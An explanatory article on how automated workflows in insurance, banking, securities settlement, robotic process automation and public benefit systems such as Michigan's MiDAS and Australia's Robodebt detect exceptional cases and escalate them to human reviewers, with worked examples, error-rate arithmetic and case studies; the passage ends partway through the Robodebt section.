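# How automated workflows send exceptional cases to a human

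## What is an exception, and how does it fail to reach a person?

Many organisations let software decide their routine cases and keep people for the rest. In life insurance, for example, suppose two people of the same age apply online for the same amount of cover. The first works in an office, does not smoke and reports no illnesses. These answers all fall within the ranges that the insurer's rules cover, so the program issues a policy within minutes. The second gives the same answers, except that she reports having had kidney surgery. The rules add a surcharge for this because whoever wrote them was thinking of kidney disease, but she is healthy and had the surgery to give a kidney to her brother. The online form has no question about the reason for the surgery. An underwriter, the employee who judges risks for the insurer, could learn the reason by asking her and might well set a different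 price.

The second application is an *exception*, a case that the workflow's rules or model were not built for or would decide wrongly. Passing a case from the automated system to a person is *escalation* (insurers call it referral), and the person who receives it is the *reviewer*, whatever their job title. If the program charges the kidney donor the surcharge, that is a *missed exception*, an exception that the system processes as if it were routine. The opposite mistake is an *unnecessary escalation*, such as sending the office worker's application to an underwriter when the program would have handled it correctly.

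Workflows like this have different names in different trades. In finance, straight-through processing means handling a transaction from start to finish with no human step. A payment drops out of it when, for example, a field is missing or the amount exceeds what the bank's rules allow the software to handle. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats scripted steps in other programs as a clerk would, such as opening a form, copying a field and pressing a button. The script has no step for a screen or value its developers did not anticipate. Clinical decision support is software that warns or advises clinicians while they order or treat. It escalates a case by showing an alert to the clinician, who is already at the screen and can override the alert, meaning dismiss it and carry on. A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, often over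 many steps, such as reading a complaint, looking up the account and issuing a refund. Its developers cannot list every situation in advance, so whether it stops to ask a person depends partly on the model's own output.

Exceptions are common in some workflows. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied order processing at a large electronics manufacturer. The firm put about 100,000 orders a year through software that was supposed to need only limited human help, yet it employed 100 people to check and correct the results. Every order needed some manual intervention, partly because Strong and Miller define an exception broadly, as any case that computers cannot process correctly without it. The scheduling program picked only a month for each order, so a person always had to pick the week. That looks more like unfinished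 automation than a stream of odd cases. A more informative figure is the 8% of orders, some 8,000 a year, that left the process with an exception nobody had caught. Most of these exceptions surfaced in the factory and others at the customer's site, in some cases as products that did not work. These figures come from one firm in the early 1990s, and other workflows will have very different ones.

### Five steps, and how each one fails

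Handling an exception well takes several steps, any of which can fail while the others work. The system has to detect the exception and route it to someone, who has to attend to it and decide it correctly. The outcome then has to get back to whoever maintains the rules, so that the next such case goes better.

In Arkansas, an automated system for allocating home care failed to detect an exceptional case. The state pays for home care for some disabled people, and until 2016 a nurse decided how many hours each of them received. An algorithm then took over that decision, using a survey of each person's abilities and health problems (The Markup, 2020). The survey asked about foot problems, and *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that an assessor recorded none for one person because the person was an amputee. The example comes from Kevin De Liban, the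 lawyer who sued the state, and does not include how many hours the person lost because of that answer. Such cases are hard to detect because the form was complete and the answer was literally true, so a check for missing or invalid entries would have found nothing. A separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy, which the software vendor admitted, gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

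A system can also detect a problem without sending it to anyone who can act on it. In October 2020 a medical centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began to use a new electronic health record. Clinicians chose each order's destination from a menu, but the software could not deliver some orders to the destinations chosen. It put them in a holding area for such orders, called the unknown queue. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, found that staff started work without knowing about the queue. The software gave the ordering clinician no warning, so the order looked complete. More than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue by June 2021, and clinical reviewers later identified 149 adverse events, two of them major. In one of the major events, nobody scheduled psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient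 at risk of suicide, who later contacted a crisis line with a razor in his hand.

The department's deputy secretary blamed mainly human error, such as data entry mistakes, and objected that about 77% of the orders were radiology studies that should not have been counted. VA OIG rejected both points and added that the old record system would have alerted the clinician and refused the signature. Even if human error was the main cause, the routing still failed, because such a queue is meant to catch mistaken entries.

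At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, staff received error messages by email and nobody attended to them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the firm's losses of 1 August 2012 to a technician who had not copied new code to one of eight servers. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the order router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was an old function that should no longer have been there. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. When the market opened at 9:30, the server without the new code began to turn 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades over 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one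 account at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit and lagged when volumes were high. Knight settled without admitting the findings.

Reviewers who do open the case may lack the means to judge it. Around 2011, Idaho introduced a formula that cut home-care funds for some severely disabled people by as much as 42%, and the state at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. According to Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union, which sued, the officials who heard appeals did not understand the formula and considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question a result. Lecher describes a similar problem in Arkansas, where nine of 196 people who appealed at one point won, most of them on procedural grounds. A low success rate does not prove that the other decisions were wrong, and both accounts come from the claimants' side.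 Still, an appeal is a weak test of a calculation that the person hearing it cannot follow. The software flagged none of these cases, which reached a reviewer only because the people affected complained.

The fifth step, feedback, is the easiest to neglect because work continues without it. At the electronics manufacturer, the program that assigned each component to a factory worked correctly at first. The company then added some plants, consolidated others and changed its rules for dividing the work, so the program's assignments became outdated. Order processors learned its typical mistakes and corrected them by hand, though they occasionally chose another wrong factory. Strong and Miller observe that such work-arounds make repair less urgent, and that maintainers may never get the information they need to begin it. Manual checks can also become outdated. Staff at the same firm kept up special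 checks on orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the problems had stopped.

### Foreseen and unforeseen exceptions

Designers foresee some exceptions, such as a missing date of birth or a claim above a set amount. They can write a test for each, name the person who will receive the case and tell that person what to do. None of that preparation exists for the kidney donor or the amputee, because nobody had them in mind when writing the rules.

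In *Workflow Exception Patterns*, Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede draw on the research literature and commercial products to sort the events that workflow software can detect into five groups: a task fails, a deadline passes, data or staff are unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the case violates a constraint. For each group they list possible responses, such as restarting the task, giving it to someone else or undoing its effects. The scheme depends on their explicit assumption that the software can immediately detect an exception and identify its type. Designers can specify a handler, the procedure that deals with an exception, only for types they expect.

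An unforeseen exception breaks this assumption at the first step. Rule-based software checks each case against written conditions and lets it through if it meets none of the conditions for stopping. Two programs at the electronics manufacturer illustrate the difference, although Strong and Miller sort exceptions by cause, not by whether anyone foresaw them. One program worked out how the components of an order fitted together. It got 98% of orders right, and for the other 2% it reported that it could not finish and why, so a technician could take over. The program that assigned factories gave no signal when it was wrong, so staff had to scan every line of every order to find its mistakes, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the task.

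The later steps are also harder for an unforeseen case, because nobody has decided in advance whose job it is and the reviewer has no procedure to follow. In *A Collaborative Framework for Unexpected Exception Handling*, Mourão and Antunes treat recovery from such cases as joint problem-solving, in which people revise their diagnosis as they gather information and may need tools outside the workflow system.

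They also argue that expected and unexpected exceptions lie on a continuum, with cases in between where an organisation's rules only partly apply. The kidney donor is one of these, because the insurer's rule for kidney surgery was not written for donors. Designers also leave out some predictable exceptions because including them would make the model too complex. The manufacturer did this with its largest products. The program it put into service could handle only 80% of those orders, against a company standard of 95%, and people handled the rare and complicated remainder. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the software passes on the orders it can't handle correctly.

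A firm can foresee an exception and still handle it badly. The same firm knew that customers liked to change their orders late, so it prohibited changes within 30 days of delivery and built that rule into its software. Customers changed their orders anyway, since they could refuse the goods, and staff had to resubmit some of the revised orders as new ones.

### When exceptions are rare

Even a good detector will send people mostly routine cases if exceptions are rare. In a hypothetical workflow with 10,000 cases, of which 1% are exceptions, a detector that catches 90% of the exceptions but also flags 5% of the routine cases would send people 90 exceptions and 495 routine cases. The same calculation applies to any workflow.

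| | Escalated | Processed automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Routine cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 escalations, 90 are real exceptions, or about 15%. In general, this share is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of exceptions among all cases, c the share of exceptions that the detector catches and f the share of routine cases that it wrongly flags. When p is small, the second term in the denominator is usually the larger one, because routine cases far outnumber exceptions. Here, the detector wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 routine cases, which adds 495 false escalations to the 90 real ones.

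If the detector caught all 100 exceptions but still flagged 5% of routine cases, the share of its escalations that were real exceptions would rise only to about 17%. Cutting the wrongly flagged share from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to about 48%. If 10% of cases were exceptions, two thirds of the original detector's escalations would be real. A detector's accuracy is therefore little help in predicting how many of a reviewer's cases will be real exceptions unless we also know how common exceptions are in that workflow. The original detector's 15% is still far better than the 1% a reviewer would find by picking cases at random.

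The 90% catch rate also needs some care, because an organisation can measure it only on exceptions it already knows about, and most of those will be of kinds that somebody foresaw. The rate may be far lower for unforeseen exceptions, and the table's count of ten misses does not include them because nobody has recognised them as exceptions.

Detection is only the first of four steps. If detection, routing, attention and decision each succeed nine times in ten, independently of one another, the organisation deals correctly with about 66 of its 100 exceptions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Assuming independence is optimistic, because the 495 routine cases go to the same reviewers as the 90 real exceptions, lengthening the queue and giving people a reason to dismiss the next alert unread. A detector tuned to catch a few more exceptions can therefore leave fewer of them properly handled if it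 also produces many more unnecessary escalations.

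## How do insurers and banks decide which cases need no human?

Insurers and banks rely largely on written rules to pick out the cases that need a person. When someone applies online for life insurance, the software first checks that every required answer is there and plausible, then compares the answers with outside data. Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), surveyed 27 American programmes in autumn 2024 for *Accelerated underwriting trends*, and all of them routinely use prescription histories, driving records and a shared index of earlier insurance applications. Eligibility rules limit the automatic route to certain products, ages and amounts of cover. Some answers prompt follow-up questions. For example, an applicant who reports asthma may have to say whether it has put them in hospital. Finally, the software turns the risk factors into a score and, depending on the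 result, issues a policy, declines the application or escalates it to a person. The order of these steps varies. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 US life insurers, 69% of those that answered the question request most of their outside data only after checking eligibility.

Claims software might pay for a cracked windscreen automatically if the policy covers glass and was in force when the damage happened, and the bill is below a limit. It would send any other claim to a claims handler.

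### Three applicants and one set of rules

The table gives an invented set of rules for life insurance and the results for three invented applicants.

| Step | Rule | Teacher, 35 | Electrician, 44 | Accountant, 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | All answers present and plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Outside data | Escalate if the pharmacy record contradicts the answers | Inhaler, as reported | Insulin, not reported | No prescriptions, as reported |
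| Eligibility | Age 18 to 50, cover up to $500,000 | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
| Follow-up questions | Escalate for a recent hospital stay, or for flying, diving, climbing or motor racing | Mild asthma, no hospital stay | Not reached | Nothing to report |
| Score | Mild asthma 1 point, smoking 3, drink-driving 3; issue at 0–2, escalate at 3–5, decline at 6 or more | 1 | Not reached | 0 |
| Result | | Issue | Escalate | Issue |

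The rules were made for applicants like the teacher. The electrician may have hidden his diabetes, or the pharmacy may have confused him with another customer. An underwriter can find out by asking. The accountant is healthy and has answered every question truthfully, but she plans to row alone across the Atlantic next winter. An underwriter who knew this might postpone the policy or charge more. The form does not mention rowing, so the software gives her a better score than the teacher.

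The insurer could add rowing to the list, which would help with the next rower but not with an applicant who keeps venomous snakes. It could also ask whether the applicant does anything else dangerous. Only people who consider their hobby dangerous would mention it, and an underwriter would have to read the replies, many of them about skiing holidays. A broader question therefore finds more exceptions but also leads to more unnecessary escalations.

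### How insurers write the triggers

Common triggers for escalation are missing data, a value out of range, a conflict between sources, an amount above the limit the software can approve, and an excluded class of customer. A trigger can be a single line of code. BriteCore, which sells software to insurers, gives the example of a property insurance rule that passes an application if the property has fewer than three mortgagees (lenders with a claim on it). If the application passes all the rules, the policy becomes active on submission. If it fails one, the agent selling the policy has to request a review from an underwriter, who sees the reasons and accepts or declines the application.

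Beacon Mutual's *Underwriting Exceptions Management* (2026), a help page from an American business insurer, lists similar triggers, including a premium above a threshold, certain industry codes and businesses that supply temporary staff.

Each kind of trigger misses some cases. A check for missing data doesn't catch a misleading answer, as with the amputee in Arkansas. Separate range checks on blood pressure and cholesterol can both pass a person whose readings are each just inside the limit but would together worry a doctor. Comparing two sources doesn't reveal a fact that is missing from both. Limits on the amount send the cases with the largest potential losses to a person, but they miss an unusual risk on a small policy.

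A rule that excludes certain classes works only if somebody chooses the right class. At Beacon Mutual, an agent whose proposal fails because of its industry code can look up the correct code and resubmit. This saves an underwriter's time when the original code was a mistake, but it could also help an agent who is looking for a code that passes.

The feedback step can fail because underwriters who keep seeing the same odd case often can't add a trigger for it themselves. BriteCore's customers, for example, have to send a support request so that an engineer can write the rule.

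### Simple products and medical underwriting

Insurers learned early that the product largely determines how much they can automate. Batty, Moore and McCarty interviewed 14 life insurers for *Automated Life Underwriting* (2010), a study for the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body. Eight used software to decide applications for simple products. These products often limited cover to $100,000 or $250,000, and applicants answered a limited set of questions and took no medical tests. The software typically decided 80% of these applications, and one company reached 95%.

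Four insurers translated their medical underwriting manuals into rules, but struggled to get the software to issue more than a third of policies directly. Many applicants needed a doctor's statement, which did not fit into a database, so their cases went to an underwriter. Other applications contained data errors or were too complex for the existing rules. Some systems had many thousands of rules, and several insurers doubted that they could maintain them.

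In another group of four insurers (two companies used more than one approach), the software only flagged out-of-range values, and an underwriter decided every case. This was easier to build because nobody had to write rules for how risk factors combine. Half of this group were satisfied with their savings, compared with 83% of the insurers that automated simple products and none of those that automated medical underwriting. The groups are tiny, and Batty and colleagues did not choose them to represent the industry, but the insurers' reasons are specific enough to take seriously.

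The 80% also overstates how well the software judges cases. Insurers collect less information for simple products, so there is less to trigger a rule. Some insurers also declined applicants who appeared to be higher risk instead of sending them to an underwriter, and those declines count as decisions made by the software. Declining these applicants can raise an insurer's straight-through rate without making it better at handling unusual cases.

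Insurers had made little progress by 2024 towards deciding cases from electronic health records without an underwriter, according to Munich Re's *EHRs in Focus*. More than 80% of the insurers surveyed planned to do so, but fewer than half of those expected it within the next year or two. Language models can now read free text, which removes part of the difficulty. *AI and Life Underwriting in Transition* (Poon-Affat, 2026) reports that an expert panel convened by the Society of Actuaries still considered the benefits uneven and heavily dependent on an insurer's data and workflow design.

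### What the insurers' rates count

Insurers' straight-through rates range from about 11% to 85%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they count. Of the 2024 applications for individual life insurance in Gen Re's survey, about 12% were eligible for a fully automated decision and another 47% for accelerated underwriting with some human involvement. The remaining 41% went through traditional underwriting. Accelerated underwriting lets an applicant skip the medical examination or the blood and urine tests, but an underwriter may still make the decision.

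The 12% is therefore the share of applications that qualified for the automatic route by product, age and amount, and some of them may have gone to an underwriter anyway. The share rises to about 20% if we leave out the 41% that went the traditional way.

PartnerRe's *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), a survey by another reinsurer, reports a much higher average of 38% of eligible applicants, with individual insurers ranging from 5% to 70%. But accelerated cases may still involve an underwriter. Munich Re's survey measured acceleration without any underwriter review separately and found that it averaged 11%.

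Munich Re also found that acceleration rates had barely moved since 2020, and it offers three possible reasons. Insurers had opened their programmes to larger policies, which need more scrutiny. New sources of medical data had revealed conditions that the older ones missed. Some insurers may also have deliberately held their rates down because applicants misreport their health. Despite the flat rates, the insurers expected, on average, to underwrite 49% of their business without an underwriter by 2030.

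Gen Re and Munich Re both exclude the simplest products, on which automation did best in 2010. Rates elsewhere are far higher. Insurance Business' *Automation surges in US group medical underwriting* reports that an average of 69% of US group insurance applications requiring evidence of health went straight through, among companies that supplied both counts needed to calculate the rate. In Britain, Health & Protection gives 2024 rates from UnderwriteMe, a platform that sells several insurers' policies: 85% for life cover, 80% for critical illness and 62% for income protection. The lower figure for income protection is probably because it pays out when illness stops someone working, so many more conditions matter to the insurer. The insurer Legal & General (2026) puts its own rate at over 80% in material for financial advisers.

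Seeman and Goehrke (2023) note in *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* that the industry has no standard definition of a straight-through rate, so the sevenfold difference between the British and American figures is not a reliable measure of how much better British software is. The figures also all concern underwriting. They are a poor guide to claims, where the insurer is paying money out and has different reasons to involve a person.

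### Matching payments and securities trades

A bank's payment software similarly checks that the account number and bank code are valid, that the customer has enough money, that the amount is within the limit and that neither party appears on a sanctions list. A payment that fails a check goes to a repair queue, where a clerk might add a missing code or work out whether the payee merely shares a name with somebody on the list.

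Software has more information to check in a securities trade, because two parties record the same deal separately. Suppose a pension fund's manager buys 10,000 shares through a broker. The manager and the broker each send the price, quantity and account details to a matching service, which compares them. The custodian, the bank that holds the fund's assets, needs the same details. In the United States, the investor's side, often through its custodian, also formally agrees to the broker's record of the trade, a step called affirmation. The trade then settles, meaning the shares and the money change hands. If the records disagree or an account number is missing, employees have to find the correct details.

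Since May 2024, most US trades have had to settle one business day after the trade instead of two, which leaves less time to fix problems. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs the main US settlement systems, tracks the share of eligible trades that the parties affirm by 9 pm on the day of the trade. DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) reports that this share rose from 88.4% in May 2024 to 94.8% in April 2026, so the share that missed the deadline fell by more than half.

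A trade can miss the deadline without being a difficult case. Where only the custodian can affirm, 80% of trades were affirmed by 9 pm and 91% by midnight, so many of those that missed the deadline were only a few hours late. The parties can also send an unaffirmed trade directly to the depository, although IHS Markit reports that this costs the deliverer three times as much and the receiver twice as much.

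Faster affirmation has not reduced failed settlements. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the fail rate rose from 2.00% to 2.14% at DTCC's clearing house and from 2.83% to 3.01% at its depository. These small differences between two single months do not show that next-day settlement made matters worse. Affirmation cannot prevent every failure, because a seller who does not have the shares will fail to deliver them even if everyone agrees on the details. Other failures come from bad data, such as what DTCC describes as incorrect or mismatched places of settlement, meaning the depository where the exchange should happen.

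In October 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *US corporate securities settlement failures hit four-year high* that primary dealers, the banks that trade directly with the US central bank, had $136 billion of failed settlements in one week, the second-highest weekly total since 2015. This does not contradict DTCC's fairly steady rates for equities, because the figure is an amount of money in one part of the market and can rise because trading has grown.

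Matching rates need to be read as carefully as the insurers' figures. DTCC's *T+1 Readiness Metrics* (2026) shows that users of its matching platform matched 98.9% of US trades and 97.6% of British ones on the day of the trade in early 2026. Jakubowski's *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition* (2026) describes research by DTCC and the firm ValueExchange which found that 68% of firms still do some matching by hand. These findings are compatible because the match rates count trades on an automated platform, while the 68% counts firms that match even a few trades manually. DTCC sells matching services, so it has an interest in both findings.

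A match shows only that two records agree. If a trader enters the wrong amount, as one at Citigroup did in 2022, both records may contain the same mistake.

The US securities regulator, the SEC, requires some of the information that insurers' rates lack. Its 2023 rule shortening the settlement cycle also requires central matching services to promote straight-through processing and report on their progress every year. The reports must include figures on how far the services' users rely on manual and automated processes.

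### What a high rate is worth

Speed is the clearest benefit. In Gen Re's survey, decisions took an average of 9 days with accelerated underwriting and 28 days with traditional underwriting. However, the accelerated cases tend to be simpler, and an underwriter reviewed some of them.

The evidence on cost is more mixed. Half of the insurers that Batty and colleagues interviewed were enthusiastic about their savings, and those that gave figures reported saving 20% to 80% of underwriting costs. Others saved little or had slightly higher costs. At three companies the software requested doctors' statements more often than underwriters had, and at one of them the expense cancelled out the savings.

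Insurers' audits in the same study also suggested that software interpreted information at least as consistently as underwriters did. One company expected fewer errors, so it assumed 5% lower mortality when it set its prices, and its limited claims data so far matched that assumption. But if the software has no rule about dangerous hobbies, it will issue a standard policy to every applicant who has one, such as an ocean rower, whereas an underwriter who forgets to ask makes a mistake on only one file.

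Customers may be more likely to buy when they get an immediate answer. Gen Re found that 86% of approved applications on the automatic route became policies, compared with 63% on the traditional route. But Munich Re found that approved applicants were least likely to take up a policy at the insurers with the highest acceleration rates. Those insurers more often sold directly to consumers, while insurers that sold through their own agents had low acceleration rates and high take-up. The sales channel and the type of customer could therefore explain much of the gap Gen Re found.

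Life insurers estimate how much higher mortality will be among people who skipped the medical tests than among people who went through full underwriting. They call this difference mortality slippage. About two thirds of the insurers in Gen Re's survey put it at between 6% and 15%. Many check it with random holdouts, giving the full tests to a random sample of applicants who could have skipped them. Gen Re's *From AU to Next Gen*, which draws on the previous year's survey, reports that slippage has been rising. Slippage includes cases that underwriters reviewed, so it measures the effect of skipping the tests more than the effect of removing the underwriter.

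Most insurers build slippage into their prices, which is a sensible way to handle missed exceptions if only the insurer's total losses matter. But it doesn't help an applicant whom the rules treat too harshly, like the kidney donor. Her policy counts towards the straight-through rate just as a correct one does.

The rate also doesn't measure how long the other applicants wait. In Simons (2025), *Underwriting a protection pinch point as ‘unprecedented’ backlogs found*, a British mortgage broker's insurance director says that some insurers process about 85% of healthy customers' applications straight through, while cases that need further investigation face severe delays. Another adviser said one insurer had reported a backlog of 47 working days. The adviser mainly blamed a shortage of underwriters.

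Automation may make that shortage harder to fix. Three insurers in the 2010 study had trained junior underwriters on small or simple applications, but found that the software now handled those cases.

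## Why do software robots and rule systems process cases that do not fit?

Software robots and rule systems follow fixed steps, and they can often complete every step on a case that nobody anticipated. Suppose a company uses robotic process automation (RPA) to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. The robot opens the next invoice in a queue, finds the total by its label or its position on the screen, and copies it. It then pastes the number into the amount field in the accounting program and presses "Save". The company doesn't have to rebuild either program, because the robot uses the same screens as a clerk would.

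The robot therefore depends on those screens staying the same. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in language-model agents, describes conventional robots as brittle because a moved button or renamed form field can make them fail.

### Errors that a robot reports

RPA developers distinguish system exceptions from business exceptions. A system exception is a technical problem, such as a failed login, a program that times out or a screen that has changed. A business exception is a problem with the data, such as an invoice with no order number.

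Trying again often solves a system exception, since a program that timed out at 9:00 may work at 9:05. It rarely solves a business exception, such as an invoice with no order number, because the number will still be missing. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) advises developers to make the robot log a business exception and go on to the next item in the queue, so one bad invoice doesn't delay the rest. A clerk can deal with the logged invoice later. The table shows how this might work for four invented invoices.

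| Invoice | What happens | Robot's response | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing unusual | Copies the total and saves it | Completed |
| 2 | The accounting program times out | Restarts the program and tries again | Completed on second attempt |
| 3 | The order number is missing | Leaves the invoice for a clerk | Business exception |
| 4 | A supplier that always billed in euros bills 9,000 US dollars | Enters 9,000 in the field for euros | Completed |

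If the developer has not specified how the robot should handle an error, the robot stops, according to *Exception handling*, a page in IBM's RPA manual. This is inconvenient but fairly safe, because somebody will notice that the invoices are no longer being processed.

The failure also has to reach the larger process the robot belongs to. Camunda's *Error Handling*, a manual for software that coordinates such processes, describes a setting for errors that no part of the process is designed to catch. The process fails and leaves an exception in the system logs if the setting is on, but can simply end if it is off.

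### When the script finishes but the result is wrong

The log shows no problem with invoice 4. The robot found the field, the amount was a valid number and the program accepted it. This is a *silent failure*, in which the script completes but the result is wrong. The invoice would not count as an exception in an RPA manual because the software raised no error, but the script was not built for this kind of case.

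A changed screen can also cause a silent failure. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and puts the amount before tax where the total used to be, a robot that reads the total from a fixed position will copy the wrong figure from every invoice. Error handling can make matters worse. If the developer programs the robot to continue after a failed copy, it may paste the previous invoice's total, still on the clipboard, into the next record.

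There is little research on how often this happens. Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024), in *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, note that many publications cover the technology's benefits but only a few examine the difficulties of adopting it. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) tested whether variation in a robot's processing times is related to its success rate, using 12 real processes, ten of them from banking. Two human resources processes succeeded in 69% of 420 cases and 82% of 380 cases, respectively. Twelve processes are too few to give a general failure rate, and a success rate may miss silent failures if it relies on the robot's own log. Timing wouldn't necessarily reveal them either, since entering 9,000 in the wrong currency takes no longer than entering it in the right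 one.

People who check a robot's work may see only what it reports. Chi Mei Medical Center, a hospital in Taiwan, wanted a robot to audit its electronic invoices. *Automating the audit of electronic invoices with a soft robot* (2024) explains that auditors could then review just a spreadsheet of the robot's findings, but it also cites a warning that such robots may produce incorrect findings. If the spreadsheet lists only suspicious invoices, the auditors will catch false alarms but miss the bad invoices that the robot passed.

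The usual advice to automate only suitable processes is sensible, but a company can follow it only if it knows what its exceptions are. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) draws on earlier research to list what makes a process suitable, including structured data, stable systems and few or no departures from the normal sequence. *Hybrid Approach to Automation, RPA and Machine Learning* (2018) argues that many organisations know too little about their own processes, especially about how staff handle exceptions and take shortcuts. If a clerk has always converted dollar invoices without mentioning it, the written procedure will not include that step, and the developer will have no reason to add it.

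### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

Two public benefit systems applied fixed rules to far more serious decisions. Like RPA robots, they could finish processing a case and record a wrong result as a decision. They were not strictly RPA, because they calculated results from government records instead of imitating a clerk working through other programs' screens.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how it worked. When an employer's wage report conflicted with a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If the person did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the default finding was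 that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

MiDAS then demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. People had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the state intercepted their tax refunds and, if that was not enough, took money from their wages. Fraud depends on intent, and the court noted that the program could not determine whether a person had intended to mislead.

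Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. When it had only an employer's quarterly total, it could spread the wages evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a cook earns $780 a week for five weeks, loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight. Her $3,900 total averages $300 a week, so she appears to have concealed $300 in each week she claimed benefits.

She could have explained this if she had seen the questionnaire. But MiDAS searched six years of records, and Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that many questionnaires went to online accounts people no longer used. One of the five plaintiffs said hers had gone to an old address, though she accepted that she should have kept her address up to date. Another admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer claiming. The agency's previous questionnaire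 had warned people that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not.

CSG, a consulting firm, advised the agency that MiDAS should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review them. However, CSG also recommended spreading wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under its proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, which would have made agreeing easier.

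### What Michigan's error rates measure

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automated fraud findings (Associated Press, 2017). The completed review covered more cases and found a lower rate. The results below come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

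| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%. These figures exclude 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals.

Investigators may well have helped, but the gap between 85% and 44% may not be entirely due to them, because the two groups could have contained different kinds of case. Staff also worked from the same decision rules as the software, and a reviewer who only repeats the program's reasoning will mostly repeat its mistakes.

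It is also unclear how much humans were involved. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the records show the case passing through its last stages within seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am, with each change marked "batch", the agency's label for an automatic step.

People could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency found that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had correctly flagged a problem in those cases but wrongly classified it as fraud. Among cases with some staff involvement, the main problem seems to have been spreading wages, which accounted for 72% of reversals about halfway through the review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing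 insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

There was also a problem with the data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records showing a major glitch when the state imported data into MiDAS. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his recommendations "went unheeded". His testimony appears in a later opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later the U.S. Department of Labor told her that fraud findings required a complete investigation and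 that an automated system could not make them. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. This growth could be mistaken for success, even though wrong decisions also added to the fund, just as they raise an insurer's straight-through rate.

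Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. In 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Gilman also reports a $20 million class-action settlement in 2024 and a separate $55 million settlement with people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were over. The second settlement was still awaiting final approval in April 2025. In November 2026 the state launched a new benefits system to replace the old one. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that officials want it to handle standard claims so that staff can give more attention to complex ones.

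### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income over a whole year. The welfare department had long compared the income that people reported with tax office records. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed selected files by hand when the two differed, according to the legal blog Barnold Law (2023). Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and gained an online platform in September 2016. It largely replaced the manual review by asking recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves. If a discrepancy remained unexplained, the department calculated the debt from averaged tax office data, as Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, acknowledges.

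In a hypothetical example of averaging, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150 a fortnight. A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all. He then loses his job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when he has no income. Averaging spreads his $26,000 over all 26 fortnights.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
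|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $975 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,525 |

He reported everything correctly and received the right amount, yet he appears to owe $5,525.

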